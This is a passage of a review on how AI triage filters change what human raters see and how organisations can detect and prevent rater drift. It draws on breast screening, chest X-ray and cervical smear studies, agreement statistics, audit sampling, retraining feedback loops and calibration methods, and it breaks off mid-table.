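*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. In five of them, software sorted mammograms by risk to decide how many people, if any, would read each one. These triage designs found about as many cancers as ordinary reading (ratio 1.02) and recalled 11% fewer women (ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.82 to 0.96).

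Four of the five studies were simulations on old mammograms. When a simulation dismisses a low-risk examination, it also deletes any recall a radiologist had made on it, and the readers cannot respond by recalling more of the remaining women. The table separates the simulations from studies with live readers.

| Study | Who read the low-risk examinations? | Change in recalls with AI |
|---|---|---|
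| Four triage simulations | Nobody, in the simulation | 8–22% lower |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 2.5% lower, possibly chance |
| MASAI, interim results | One radiologist | From 2.0% to 2.2% |
| AITIC | Nobody, in the AI strategy | From 4.8% to 5.5% |

Recalls fell in all four simulations but rose in both live triage trials. Readers' thresholds may partly explain this, but radiologists in the trials also saw the software's marks, which can draw attention to harmless spots as well as cancers. Recalls have fallen in some live programmes too. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a drop of about 20% in Denmark after AI was introduced. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports a similar drop in New South Wales, where software replaced one of the two readers for some first-time mammograms.

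The rule for settling disagreements strongly affects how many women are recalled. Where software replaced one of two readers, Sossavi and colleagues found changes in recalls ranging from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rise came from a simulation that recalled a woman if either the software or the radiologist flagged her case, without further discussion.

The software's threshold also affects the recall rate. In a Danish simulation of 257,671 mammograms, AI would have raised the rate from 2.70% to 3.36% at one setting and barely changed it (2.71%) at another. A programme whose recall rate changes after it installs a filter should check both factors before attributing the change to its radiologists.

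### What the trials did not record about the readers

MASAI followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, but neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested at the end how well the radiologists read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues describe their PRAIM data as coming from a learning phase and expect that radiologists may behave differently once they are used to the software. The software also went through ten updates during the study, which would make slow changes in the radiologists' reading hard to see.

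At least 108 of PRAIM's 119 radiologists contributed to both groups, so they continued to read some mammograms without AI for up to 20 months. The published results do not compare their early and late unaided readings. Making that comparison from the study's records might help show whether detection fell, provided the analysis accounted for the change in which examinations the radiologists chose to read without AI.

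Such a fall would also distort the main finding. If radiologists who were used to the alerts searched less carefully without them, as some of the Polish colonoscopists may have done, they would find fewer cancers in the control group, and the comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. MASAI could have the same problem if its radiologists read for both groups.

Double reading protects patients but can hide a change in one reader's performance, because the second reader may catch what the first has begun to miss. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. As a further safeguard, the software could flag a case for another look, but only if the readers had decided not to recall the woman. This design leaves the mix of cases each reader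 sees unchanged, so it offers little chance to study how filtering affects readers.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals and screening centres take large numbers of chest X-rays, many of them normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that picks out the normal ones by itself. The share it removed ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The software at the top of that range sorted about a million images from India and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

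Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and only one of those was large. Some of the same researchers ran it in Moscow, where the software classed 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays as normal. Vasilev and colleagues put clinically significant errors at 0.05% of all the X-rays. The review lists 290 abnormal images among the 315,491 that the software called normal, which is 0.09%. Costs fell by 43.7% over five months.

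Finding those 290 errors required somebody to check the images that the software had classified as normal, and the Moscow team says autonomous use still needs a legal basis. The study therefore tested the software's sorting more than it tested a workplace where normal X-rays never reach a person.

It also provides little information about the radiologists' queue. The review's table lists every X-ray that the software passed to them as truly abnormal. That is very implausible for a screening population and probably reflects how the study recorded its results. Without a realistic count of normal images in the queue, nobody can work out the prevalence the radiologists faced or whether their thresholds moved.

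RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that a 2023 Danish study proposed larger trials in which radiologists still review the X-rays that software has reported on its own. This is a sensible precaution for patients, and it would also let the radiologists keep seeing normal images.

### Cervical smears

Laboratories that read cervical smears faced the same choice decades earlier. Each slide holds many thousands of cells. Most slides have no abnormal cells, and the others may have only a handful. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a machine, AutoPap, that could select up to a quarter of slides for laboratories to report as normal without anyone looking at them.

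Henry Kitchener and colleagues tested later machines in MAVARIC, a randomised trial in Manchester with results published in 2011. The machine scanned each slide and chose the small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A reader looked at those areas and examined the whole slide only if something there seemed wrong. For two-thirds of the women, the laboratory read the same sample both this way and manually, so the comparison did not depend on which slides each method received.

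Automation-assisted reading was about 8% less sensitive than manual reading for cell changes serious enough to need treatment, and slightly more specific. It was faster, but the researchers did not recommend it. The slides that one of the machines marked as needing no further review very rarely contained a serious abnormality, so most of the lost sensitivity must have come from slides that people looked at.

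The machine may have chosen the wrong areas, so readers never saw the abnormal cells. Readers may also have seen those cells and dismissed them, either because a few cells are harder to judge without the rest of the slide or because they trusted the machine to make a problem obvious. A third possibility is that readers required more evidence before calling a slide abnormal, which would fit the small rise in specificity. The overall results cannot separate these explanations. A programme that checked only the slides the system dismissed would have concluded that the system was safe.

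Since 2019, England's cervical screening programme has tested each sample first for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and readers examine cells only from the samples that test positive. The filter is a laboratory test instead of software, but most normal samples never reach the readers, so their position is much closer to that of a moderator on a human queue than to that of any reader in the mammography trials.

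## How to tell real drift from a harder queue

When a team's results get worse, a manager usually looks first at the figures the organisation already collects, such as accuracy, agreement between raters, and speed. A change in these figures does not necessarily mean the raters have changed, and steady figures do not rule out drift.

### Why the usual figures mislead

A harder queue lowers accuracy even if the raters haven't drifted, so the date of a drop can help identify its cause. If every rater's score falls on the day the filter changed, the queue is the more likely cause. The date doesn't help if the company retrains its filter every week, because the queue then changes gradually.

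Falling agreement is just as ambiguous. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a collection of texts in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá whose annotators agreed less and less from batch to batch. The team that built it reported the decline but did not investigate the cause.

Many teams measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

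where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. If they had both passed 45 and both failed 45, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. A filter that changes the prevalence can therefore move kappa even if the raters disagree exactly as often as before. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark whose raters gave the same verdict 98.1% of the time, relies mainly on raw agreement for this reason.

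Raw agreement can miss drift, because raters who become lenient together will keep agreeing. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree perfectly.

Speed and decisiveness can be misleading signs of accuracy. Sinha and Pandey scored bookkeepers on how fast and consistent they were and how rarely they revised their own decisions. Among those who rarely revised, the group whose corrections stood 99.2% of the time scored 70.1, while the group whose corrections stood 5.2% of the time scored 76.2. The second group must have made few corrections, because nearly all the corrections in the company's records stood, but a manager who rewarded quick, steady work would still have ranked it higher.

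### Known items repeated over time

A more reliable check is to hide the same known items in the queue every few months. The filter does not affect which items are in this set, so any change in the answers must come from the raters or their working conditions. The check also works when the whole team drifts, because it compares everyone with labels agreed in advance.

Suppose a rater labels 400 known items in January and the same 400 in June. The criterion *c* in the table is

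*c* = −½[*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(1 − specificity)].

It is 0 at the midpoint between the two evidence curves and rises as the rater becomes stricter about evidence.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (of 200) | 160 | 136 |
| Acceptable posts flagged (of 200) | 30 | 14 |
| Correct overall | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| d′ | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A manager might ignore a two-point drop in overall accuracy, but the rater missed 24 more violations. The rater flagged fewer violations and fewer acceptable posts, while d′ barely moved, so the rater's criterion has shifted. If the rater had flagged the same 136 violations in June but also 48 acceptable posts, *c* would have been 0.12 and d′ would have dropped to 1.17, indicating a loss of discriminability.

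With 400 items, the 95% interval for the change in *c* runs from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the criterion almost certainly moved. The interval for d′ runs from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.5, so a modest loss of skill is still possible.

Raters may remember test items they have seen before and repeat their old answers. They may also recognize test items, especially ones that are dated, unusually clear or evenly spaced, and label them more carefully. Both problems make raters look steadier than they are on ordinary posts. Very easy items can miss a decline altogether, as the attention checks did in the image labels Mou and colleagues examined.

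Regularly replacing some of the items limits how much annotators can rely on memory, but the new items need correct labels too. If today's experts supply those labels and their standard has moved, the new set will hide the drift. An organisation can test for this by asking the experts to relabel some old items at the same time, without seeing the original answers.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system that renews its reference set in tiers. A person and a software judge label each sampled conversation separately, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. When the scores drop, the company investigates both the raters and the software without assuming which is at fault.

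### Hidden repeats of a rater's own cases

When a question has no agreed answer to test raters against, an organisation can show them cases they labelled earlier and see whether they choose the same label.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) used this method on a very subjective question. Two annotators judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in an annotator's list were repeated later under new identifiers. In a further set of phrases, one annotator gave the same label to all ten hidden repeats. Ten repeats are too few to be reassuring, because someone who changes a quarter of their labels would still match on all ten about 6% of the time.

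The method can find only changes that happen between the two labels, so repeats within a batch cannot reveal a shift between batches. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) covers a longer period, comparing each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after a large annotation job.

The direction of label changes separates drift from carelessness. Suppose a moderator relabels 200 posts and changes 30 labels, 22 from "violation" to "acceptable" and 8 the other way. Careless changes would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time, so the moderator has probably become more lenient. This test works only if the organisation chooses the posts to relabel at random. If it chooses only posts that the moderator flagged, every change will be towards leniency.

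Hidden repeats cannot detect an error that a rater makes both times. They also cannot show whether a change was for the worse, because a rater who has learned the rules better will change some labels too. Striking posts are easy to remember, so repeats may understate drift on them.

### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

Known items and repeats require extra labelling. An organisation that already has trusted labels for a sample of ordinary work can group those cases by difficulty and compare results within each group. In the invented example below, a new filter threshold took effect between January and June.

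| Difficulty | Share of queue, January | Share of queue, June | Accuracy, January | Accuracy, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 80% | 79% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 72.4% |

To hold the mix constant, multiply June's accuracy in each band by January's share and add the results:

0.50 × 94% + 0.30 × 79% + 0.20 × 55% = 81.7%.

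The harder mix accounts for about nine of the eleven points, and the remaining two may reflect a change in the raters.

The bands have to mean the same thing in both months. If the company sorts cases by the current filter's confidence, every update changes what the bands mean, so it should keep an old copy of the filter and use that to sort both months. Even then, cases within a band can become harder. Machine confidence is also a poor guide to which posts people find difficult, as with the Instagram bullying comments. If the filter now settles every easy case, nobody can calculate June's accuracy on easy cases.

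*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) accounts for difficulty without using bands. Each week at least three people label a sample, and their majority vote becomes the reference. The developers score both the software judge and each person against it. In a harder week the human scores spread out, which widens the range the software has to stay within.

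A manager could compare one rater with colleagues in the same way, preferably leaving that rater's own vote out of the majority. This would catch an individual who drifts but miss a team that drifts together, because the majority vote would drift too.

### Drift models from essay marking

Exam boards have long had to separate harsh markers from weak essays. Their standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates both at once. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in this form:

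ln(*P*<sub>*k*</sub>/*P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = θ − δ − λ − τ<sub>*k*</sub>.

The left side is the log odds that a marker gives score *k* rather than the score just below it. The candidate's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, the marker's severity is λ, and τ<sub>*k*</sub> is how hard it is to reach score *k*. A marker whose severity is 0.7 higher than a colleague's has about half the odds of giving the same essay the higher of two adjacent scores. If markers score overlapping sets of essays, the model can separate the effect of a harsh marker from the effect of weak work.

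The basic model gives each marker one fixed severity. Uto lets it change from one period to the next:

λ<sub>*r*,*t*</sub> ~ N(λ<sub>*r*,*t*−1</sub>, σ<sub>*r*</sub>).

Here σ<sub>*r*</sub> measures how far marker *r*'s severity tends to move between periods. A steady marker has a σ<sub>*r*</sub> near zero. Using the previous period helps estimate a marker's severity when they have scored only a few essays in the current one.

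Severity corresponds roughly to a rater's criterion. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add a separate measure of discrimination, which is how sharply each rater distinguishes better cases from worse ones. Their model lets discrimination change over the rating sequence, as it might with learning or fatigue, and also allows for the influence of the previous case.

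These models still need something to connect one month with the next, because in their formula, making every rater one unit stricter has the same effect on the scores as making every case one unit weaker. Exam boards can sometimes assume that candidates are about equally able from week to week. Nobody can assume that about the queue after a filter changes, so the model needs known items or repeated cases that appear in both months.

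### Errors in the cases the filter settled

None of these checks covers posts that the filter cleared. The organisation keeps the machine's label for those posts, so its records contain no evidence that could show the label is wrong.

Sensitivity calculated only from the queue can be misleading, as it would have been for the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues analysed. Radiologists had read every examination and caught 716 of the 864 cancers, a sensitivity of 83%. If the software had dismissed the lowest-risk 75% and the radiologists had read the rest exactly as they did, they would have caught 575 of the 641 cancers in their queue, or 90%. The other 223 cancers were among the dismissed examinations, so the programme would have caught only 67% of all the cancers. A dashboard based on the queue would have shown sensitivity rising by seven percentage points when it had actually fallen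 by sixteen.

Bernstein and colleagues could count the 223 because they knew which women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. A moderation team has no comparable record of which posts were harmful. Users may report or appeal some wrong decisions, but nobody is likely to report a harmful post in a private group whose members all approve of it.

In the bookkeeping data, the better filter would have accepted 80% of transactions, and these contained 29.1% of all the bookkeepers' corrections. By Sinha and Pandey's figures, bookkeepers corrected nearly one in ten of these transactions. They could measure this only because people had checked every transaction.

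When raters no longer check every case, an organisation needs an audit sample. It draws cases at random from the whole stream, including those the filter settled, and raters label them without seeing the filter's answer. The organisation can then estimate the true prevalence and the filter's error rate, and test raters on the ordinary cases missing from their queue.

Trust in a model can make its decline harder to notice. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated patients according to a model's predicted risk. When the model became inaccurate only for the highest-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed detection, because doctors treated most of those patients and changed the outcomes that would have revealed the error. A filter hides its mistakes more completely because nobody sees the cases it doesn't pass on.

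### How large an audit sample needs to be

To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*²

positive cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 138.3, so 139 positives. If 5% of posts are violations, the auditor has to label about 2,800 random posts to find that many. In the mammogram data, where 0.76% of examinations had cancer, it would take about 18,400.

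Detecting a change takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 85% between two periods, the auditor needs about 680 positives from each period, which means labeling about 13,700 random posts per period if 5% of posts are positive. A large platform could do this for its whole system, but no single moderator could label that many audit posts every month on top of the queue.

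Small samples can be misleading. In Jarmak's example, 100 randomly chosen items contain only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Auditors can save work by sampling some groups more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a filter clears 8,000 posts, 100 of them violations, and sends 2,000 to a human review queue, 400 of them violations. An auditor who labels one in ten of the cleared posts and half of the queue will label 1,800 posts and find about 210 violations, compared with 90 in a simple random sample of that size. The 10 from the cleared group each stand for 10 violations, and the 200 from the queue each stand for two, which gives the correct total of 500. Without this weighting, the auditor would put the prevalence at nearly 12% instead of 5%.

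The estimate of the filter's own misses would still be based on about ten posts. The true number of misses could be from roughly 50 to 180, so an auditor who mainly wants to check the filter should label more of the posts it cleared.

### When drifted labels retrain the filter

Drift can spread from the raters to the filter. Suppose moderators grow lenient and start to label veiled threats "acceptable". The company trains the next filter on those labels, and the filter begins to clear similar posts by itself. Moderators then see fewer of them and have fewer chances to correct the mistake. Agreement between the filter and the moderators stays high throughout.

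Labelling errors can also change the filter's threshold without retraining. Suppose a company lets its filter clear as many posts as it can while auditors find violations in no more than 1% of them. At first it clears 8,000 posts, and the auditors correctly estimate that 80 are violations. Later the auditors recognise only two-thirds of violations. The company could now clear 9,000 posts containing 130 violations, because the auditors would estimate only about 87, which is still under 1%. The filter would miss 50 more violations while its reported error rate fell slightly. An audit sample protects against this only if the auditors' standard stays the same, which the company can check by giving them items whose correct labels are already known.

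No published study appears to have measured the whole loop in a working labelling system, but several simulations cover parts of it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays to train models that predicted which patients would die. The simulation assumed that a doctor who believed a wrong prediction of death would stop treatment, so the patient would die and the record would confirm the prediction. The next model learned from that record. A rater who accepts a wrong suggestion corrupts the training data in the same way.

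After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 20%. In one test, the rate on clean data kept rising, while the model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed about the same. The reset failed because it used the corrupted records, in which many false alarms now counted as correct predictions. In another test, a model that the researchers never updated ended up ranking patients better than one updated on corrupted records. The damage grew more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model.

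Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the share of positive labels that match the model's predictions jumps after people begin to see those predictions. A jump is a warning sign that people are deferring to the model, although they might also agree with it more often because it helped them find real positives.

Later simulations in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a deteriorating model can seem stable, or even seem to improve, when its developers test it on labels it has influenced. Retraining more often did more damage when each update discarded older data, but frequency made no significant difference when the researchers kept the original training data. In most of these simulations, every false alarm became a label. Raters who overrule some suggestions would probably do far better.

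A feedback loop can also make a system more biased while its accuracy improves. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), each round of training added some new examples labelled by people and others labelled by the previous model. Accuracy rose as the data grew, but so did the model's bias. The human labels came from the same distribution in every round, so steady raters alone did not prevent the problem. A company that trains its filter on cases the filter settled would run the same risk.

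The loop can improve labels as well as spoil them. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe a company that trains each new model on the decisions people made with the help of the last one. The next model starts from a higher level if people improve on the current model's suggestions and a lower one if they make them worse. Quality stops changing when people make the suggestions neither better nor worse, which may happen well short of the best possible result.

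To estimate where that point might be, they asked 1,408 people to solve ten puzzles each, choosing which items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. People saw suggestions from models of varying quality. They improved on many of the suggestions but sometimes submitted something worse, and bonuses did not help. From these results, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value, but they did not run the rounds of retraining. A computer can also find the best answer to a packing puzzle, whereas a company whose raters judge insults has no such answer to compare with. Without a separate check on the labels, the company could not tell whether repeated retraining was making its results better or worse.

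## What keeps raters calibrated

Audit samples and items with known answers can reveal drift among raters, but preventing it takes other measures. Most of the measures researchers have tested change the mix of cases people see. Organisations also control when raters see the machine's answer and how long they work without it, though the support for these measures comes more from argument than from trials.

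### Putting ordinary cases back

The simplest remedy is to send raters some of the cases the filter has settled. Raters would then keep seeing plain threats and harmless jokes, which could serve as reference points for judging doubtful posts. The Texas exam markers' work included cases like these, but the agency's figures do not show whether this kept the markers' standards steady.

Raters have to label many settled cases to change the prevalence they see. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, one filter cleared 8,000 as acceptable, 100 of them wrongly, and left a queue with 20% violations. If half of the raters' work came from that queue and half from the cleared posts, prevalence would still be about 11%. To get back to 5%, they would have to label everything the filter had cleared.

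Raising prevalence takes much less work. If the filter removed the obvious violations and left a queue in which about 1% of items are violations, adding enough known violations to make up a fifth of the work would raise prevalence to about 21%. Nearly all the experiments concern this situation, in which people miss positives because they are rare.

### Bursts of targets and scattered targets

Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither splitting the display in two nor making people wait before answering removed the effect.

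The method that worked in Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments with simulated baggage X-rays was a short burst of bags, half of them containing a weapon, with feedback after each answer. The researchers inserted it in the middle of a long run of bags with few weapons and no feedback, and people then missed fewer of the weapons in the ordinary bags. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a later study in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, with many banned objects only in the fourth. They found more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

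Becker and colleagues compared adding extra targets in a short burst with scattering them through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Ordinary displays had a T one time in ten and came with no feedback. Some students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of them containing a T. Others got 50 extra displays with feedback, all containing a T, spread throughout the session. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, about equally. Scattered targets interrupt the work less and let a manager follow each person's performance over time.

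In a further experiment with 81 students, planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain did not reliably depend on feedback, so it probably arose mainly because targets seemed more common. False alarms stayed very rare, and Becker and colleagues think people became better at finding targets, not just readier to say "yes". That is hard to establish, because even if greater readiness to say "yes" explained the whole gain, it would have raised false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%.

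The benefit was also narrow. When people looked for two letters and every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, which may explain the result. A platform that planted only racial slurs should therefore not expect its moderators to catch more scams. Much of the gain came from where people looked, so it may be smaller for a moderator reading a one-line comment.

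*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) is less encouraging. It reports that inserting cases with known targets gave no better sensitivity than double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it needs a second person for every case.

### Planted threats in airport scanners

Airports already use planted targets on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require the system by law.

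Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check which settings work best.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a sample of the images, because some look artificial or show implausible situations. A screener who learned to recognise the artificial images could score well on them and still miss real weapons. Moderation teams can instead plant real posts from past months, which should be harder to recognise if the raters have not already seen them.

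### Changing the mix of known items

The planted letters and weapons were added to a search task. Epping and colleagues tested the same idea on DiagnosUs, a commercial app where people compete to label medical images for prizes of up to $30 per contest. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast. A third of the images were known items, and participants saw the right answer after judging each one. The rest were the "real" work, which came with no feedback and contained 20% blasts. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. For two groups, 20% of the known items were blasts, and for the other two, 50% were. In each pair, one group answered "yes" or "no" and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

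When half the known items were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the same real work. Blasts made up 30% of everything they saw, up from 20%. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With four healthy cells for every blast, the total number of mistakes falls only if the false alarm rate rises by less than a quarter as much as the miss rate falls. A hospital that fears a missed leukaemia more than an unnecessary second look might accept a larger rise in false alarms.

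The same approach might work in reverse. If raters in a queue full of violations flagged too readily, a manager could add more items already known to be harmless. Epping and colleagues tested only rare positives, so this is a guess.

Known items can also do harm if positives are as rare among them as in the real work. Telling people the right answer after each one then tends to make them even less willing to say "yes", as Lyu and colleagues found with coloured dots. Some researchers have countered this with misleading feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses, which made them readier to say "yes". In a mammography task, exaggerated summaries of people's misses made them flag too much. An employer who misled raters would also risk losing their trust.

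### Recalibrating the answers

An organisation can also leave the raters as they are and correct their answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this for the people who gave probabilities. If *p* is the stated probability and *f*(*p*) the corrected one, then

ln[*f*(*p*)/(1 − *f*(*p*))] = α ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + β.

Both sides of the formula are log odds. An α above 1 pushes answers away from 50%, and an α below 1 pulls them towards it. A positive β raises every answer. The researchers fitted α and β to the known items, where they had both the stated probabilities and the right answers, and then applied the formula to the real work.

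They first fitted the formula to each person separately. Then they averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and fitted the formula again to the averages. The table gives the share of blasts missed when 20% of the known items were blasts.

| Type of answer | Missed by one person | Missed by nine people combined |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
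| Probability, recalibrated for each person | 58% | About 55% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person and then for the crowd | – | About 9% |

Recalibrating individuals worked for each person judging alone. It raised misses to nearly 60% but cut false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%, so total errors fell from roughly 18 to 14 per 100 images. The raw answers imply a d′ of about 1.5. The formula for the best criterion shows that a person with that d′ should miss almost 60% of blasts to minimise errors at 20% prevalence.

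The correction went wrong when the researchers combined the answers. Each corrected probability was low because blasts were rare and one person could not tell much from one image. Nine people together have more evidence than one, but the average of their low probabilities is still low. In one set of combined labels, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts, and a 50% cut-off counted them all as healthy. A majority vote misses rare positives for the same reason.

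The second correction dealt with that. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 2.8, for example, the formula turns an average of 36% into 75% and one of 10% into 2%. In the experiment, recalibrating the crowd cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Misses also fell as more people judged each image, whereas without the second correction they stayed at around 55%.

Nine judgements per image are too expensive for most moderation teams. The known items used for fitting should contain the same share of positives as the real work. A formula fitted to a set that is half positives will give probabilities that are too high for a stream with 20% positives, and the team would have to subtract ln 4, about 1.39, from the log odds.

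Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels, tested them on new images with known answers, and found that the raters' mistakes carried over. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves. In that group, the networks trained on recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest. But every network's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on, so a company using such a network as a filter would need to recalibrate the network's probabilities as well.

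### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Raters who must answer before they see the machine's answer cannot simply copy it. In the German PRAIM study, for example, alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal.

Eisemann and colleagues report that the software classed 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious but showed alerts for only 2,233 of them. By the system's design, the other 1,726 were examinations that radiologists had already found suspicious without an alert.

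This order of work also shows, without extra testing, how often radiologists need the alerts. They needed no alert for 44% of the highly suspicious examinations. If that share fell from month to month while the software and the patient mix stayed the same, they might be starting to rely on the alerts.

PRAIM did not compare this arrangement with one that showed the marks from the start, so its results cannot show how much the first judgement protected readers from automation bias. The first judgement was also not fully independent, because the absence of a "normal" tag in the worklist was a hint. Readers who know that an alert will follow a mistake may also search less carefully the first time.

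Becker and colleagues describe visual search experiments that tested a different kind of forced first step. When people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there, they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But they also picked an item from every display, including those with no target. When other researchers then added a second step, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, this low-prevalence effect came back. The first step had made people look at the right item, but their threshold for calling it a target was still too strict.

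Asking raters for two judgements takes time, and they may stick to the first. The fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied already gave their own evidence too much weight. On a human queue, where the machine's answer adds little, it may be better to show raters evidence without a verdict and skip the second judgement.

### Choosing a label instead of approving one

Some organisations want the machine's suggestion on screen because it helps reviewers work through long texts. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore's government technology agency for checking the answers of workplace chatbots. An LLM judge grades each answer first, and the reviewer sees its grade and the passages it highlighted. The reviewer must then choose a grade from the full list of options, rather than just approve or reject the judge's grade.

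Having reviewers choose a grade from a list is meant to reduce automation bias, plausibly by making agreement and disagreement equally easy. With an approve button, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing also requires finding the right grade. In Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas experiment, annotators rejected fewer values when they had to supply a correct value for each one they rejected. However, a reviewer who is inclined to defer can still pick the grade shown on the screen.

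Tan and colleagues tried the system for three weeks with eight testers, who reviewed about 40 answers. They did not compare the two designs. Five of the six testers who filled in a questionnaire said the system made their evaluations more efficient, but that does not show whether the evaluations were more accurate.

Deference to the LLM judges would be especially harmful in this system, because a judge may work alone once its agreement with the reviewers' labels passes a threshold. Reviewers who copy a judge's mistakes help it qualify. The safest course would be to collect the labels for this test from reviewers who have not seen any judge's grade.

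### Keeping unaided skills

Hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). They first have to decide which skills are worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a debate on this among health leaders. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

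A platform could make the same argument about clearing easy posts quickly. The argument is weaker for judging those posts correctly, because every audit of the filter requires someone to do that.

**Scheduled work without AI** is an obvious way to keep a skill in use, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Unaided detection fell among the Polish colonoscopists, who already had days without the software, but not among the Japanese doctors. Neither study set out to test a schedule. Raters on a filtered queue would have to spend the scheduled time on the unfiltered stream, because switching off the suggestions would not be enough.

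Rotating raters between the queue and other work is recommended by analogy. It might stop them from adapting to one mix of cases, but they could also carry a threshold from one queue to another, as novices judging blood cells did when they stayed strict after blasts became common again. A rater who changes queues every morning might use the wrong threshold for part of each day. Starting the shift with a few known items and feedback could shorten that period, though nobody seems to have tried it.

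**Training on clear cases** has the best experimental support of the three, from the earlier studies with mammograms and pictures of skin marks. Those studies tested initial training, mostly of students, rather than refresher courses for people who had spent a year on hard cases. The cost is modest because an organisation can reuse the same clear cases for each new group of raters.

### Dividing 1,000 labels a week

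Suppose five moderators can each label 200 posts a week. The platform receives 3,500 posts a week, of which 175 break the rules. Its filter clears 2,800, including 35 violations, and sends the other 700 to the moderators. The platform could divide the moderators' 1,000 labels as follows.

| Type of case | Labels a week | Expected violations |
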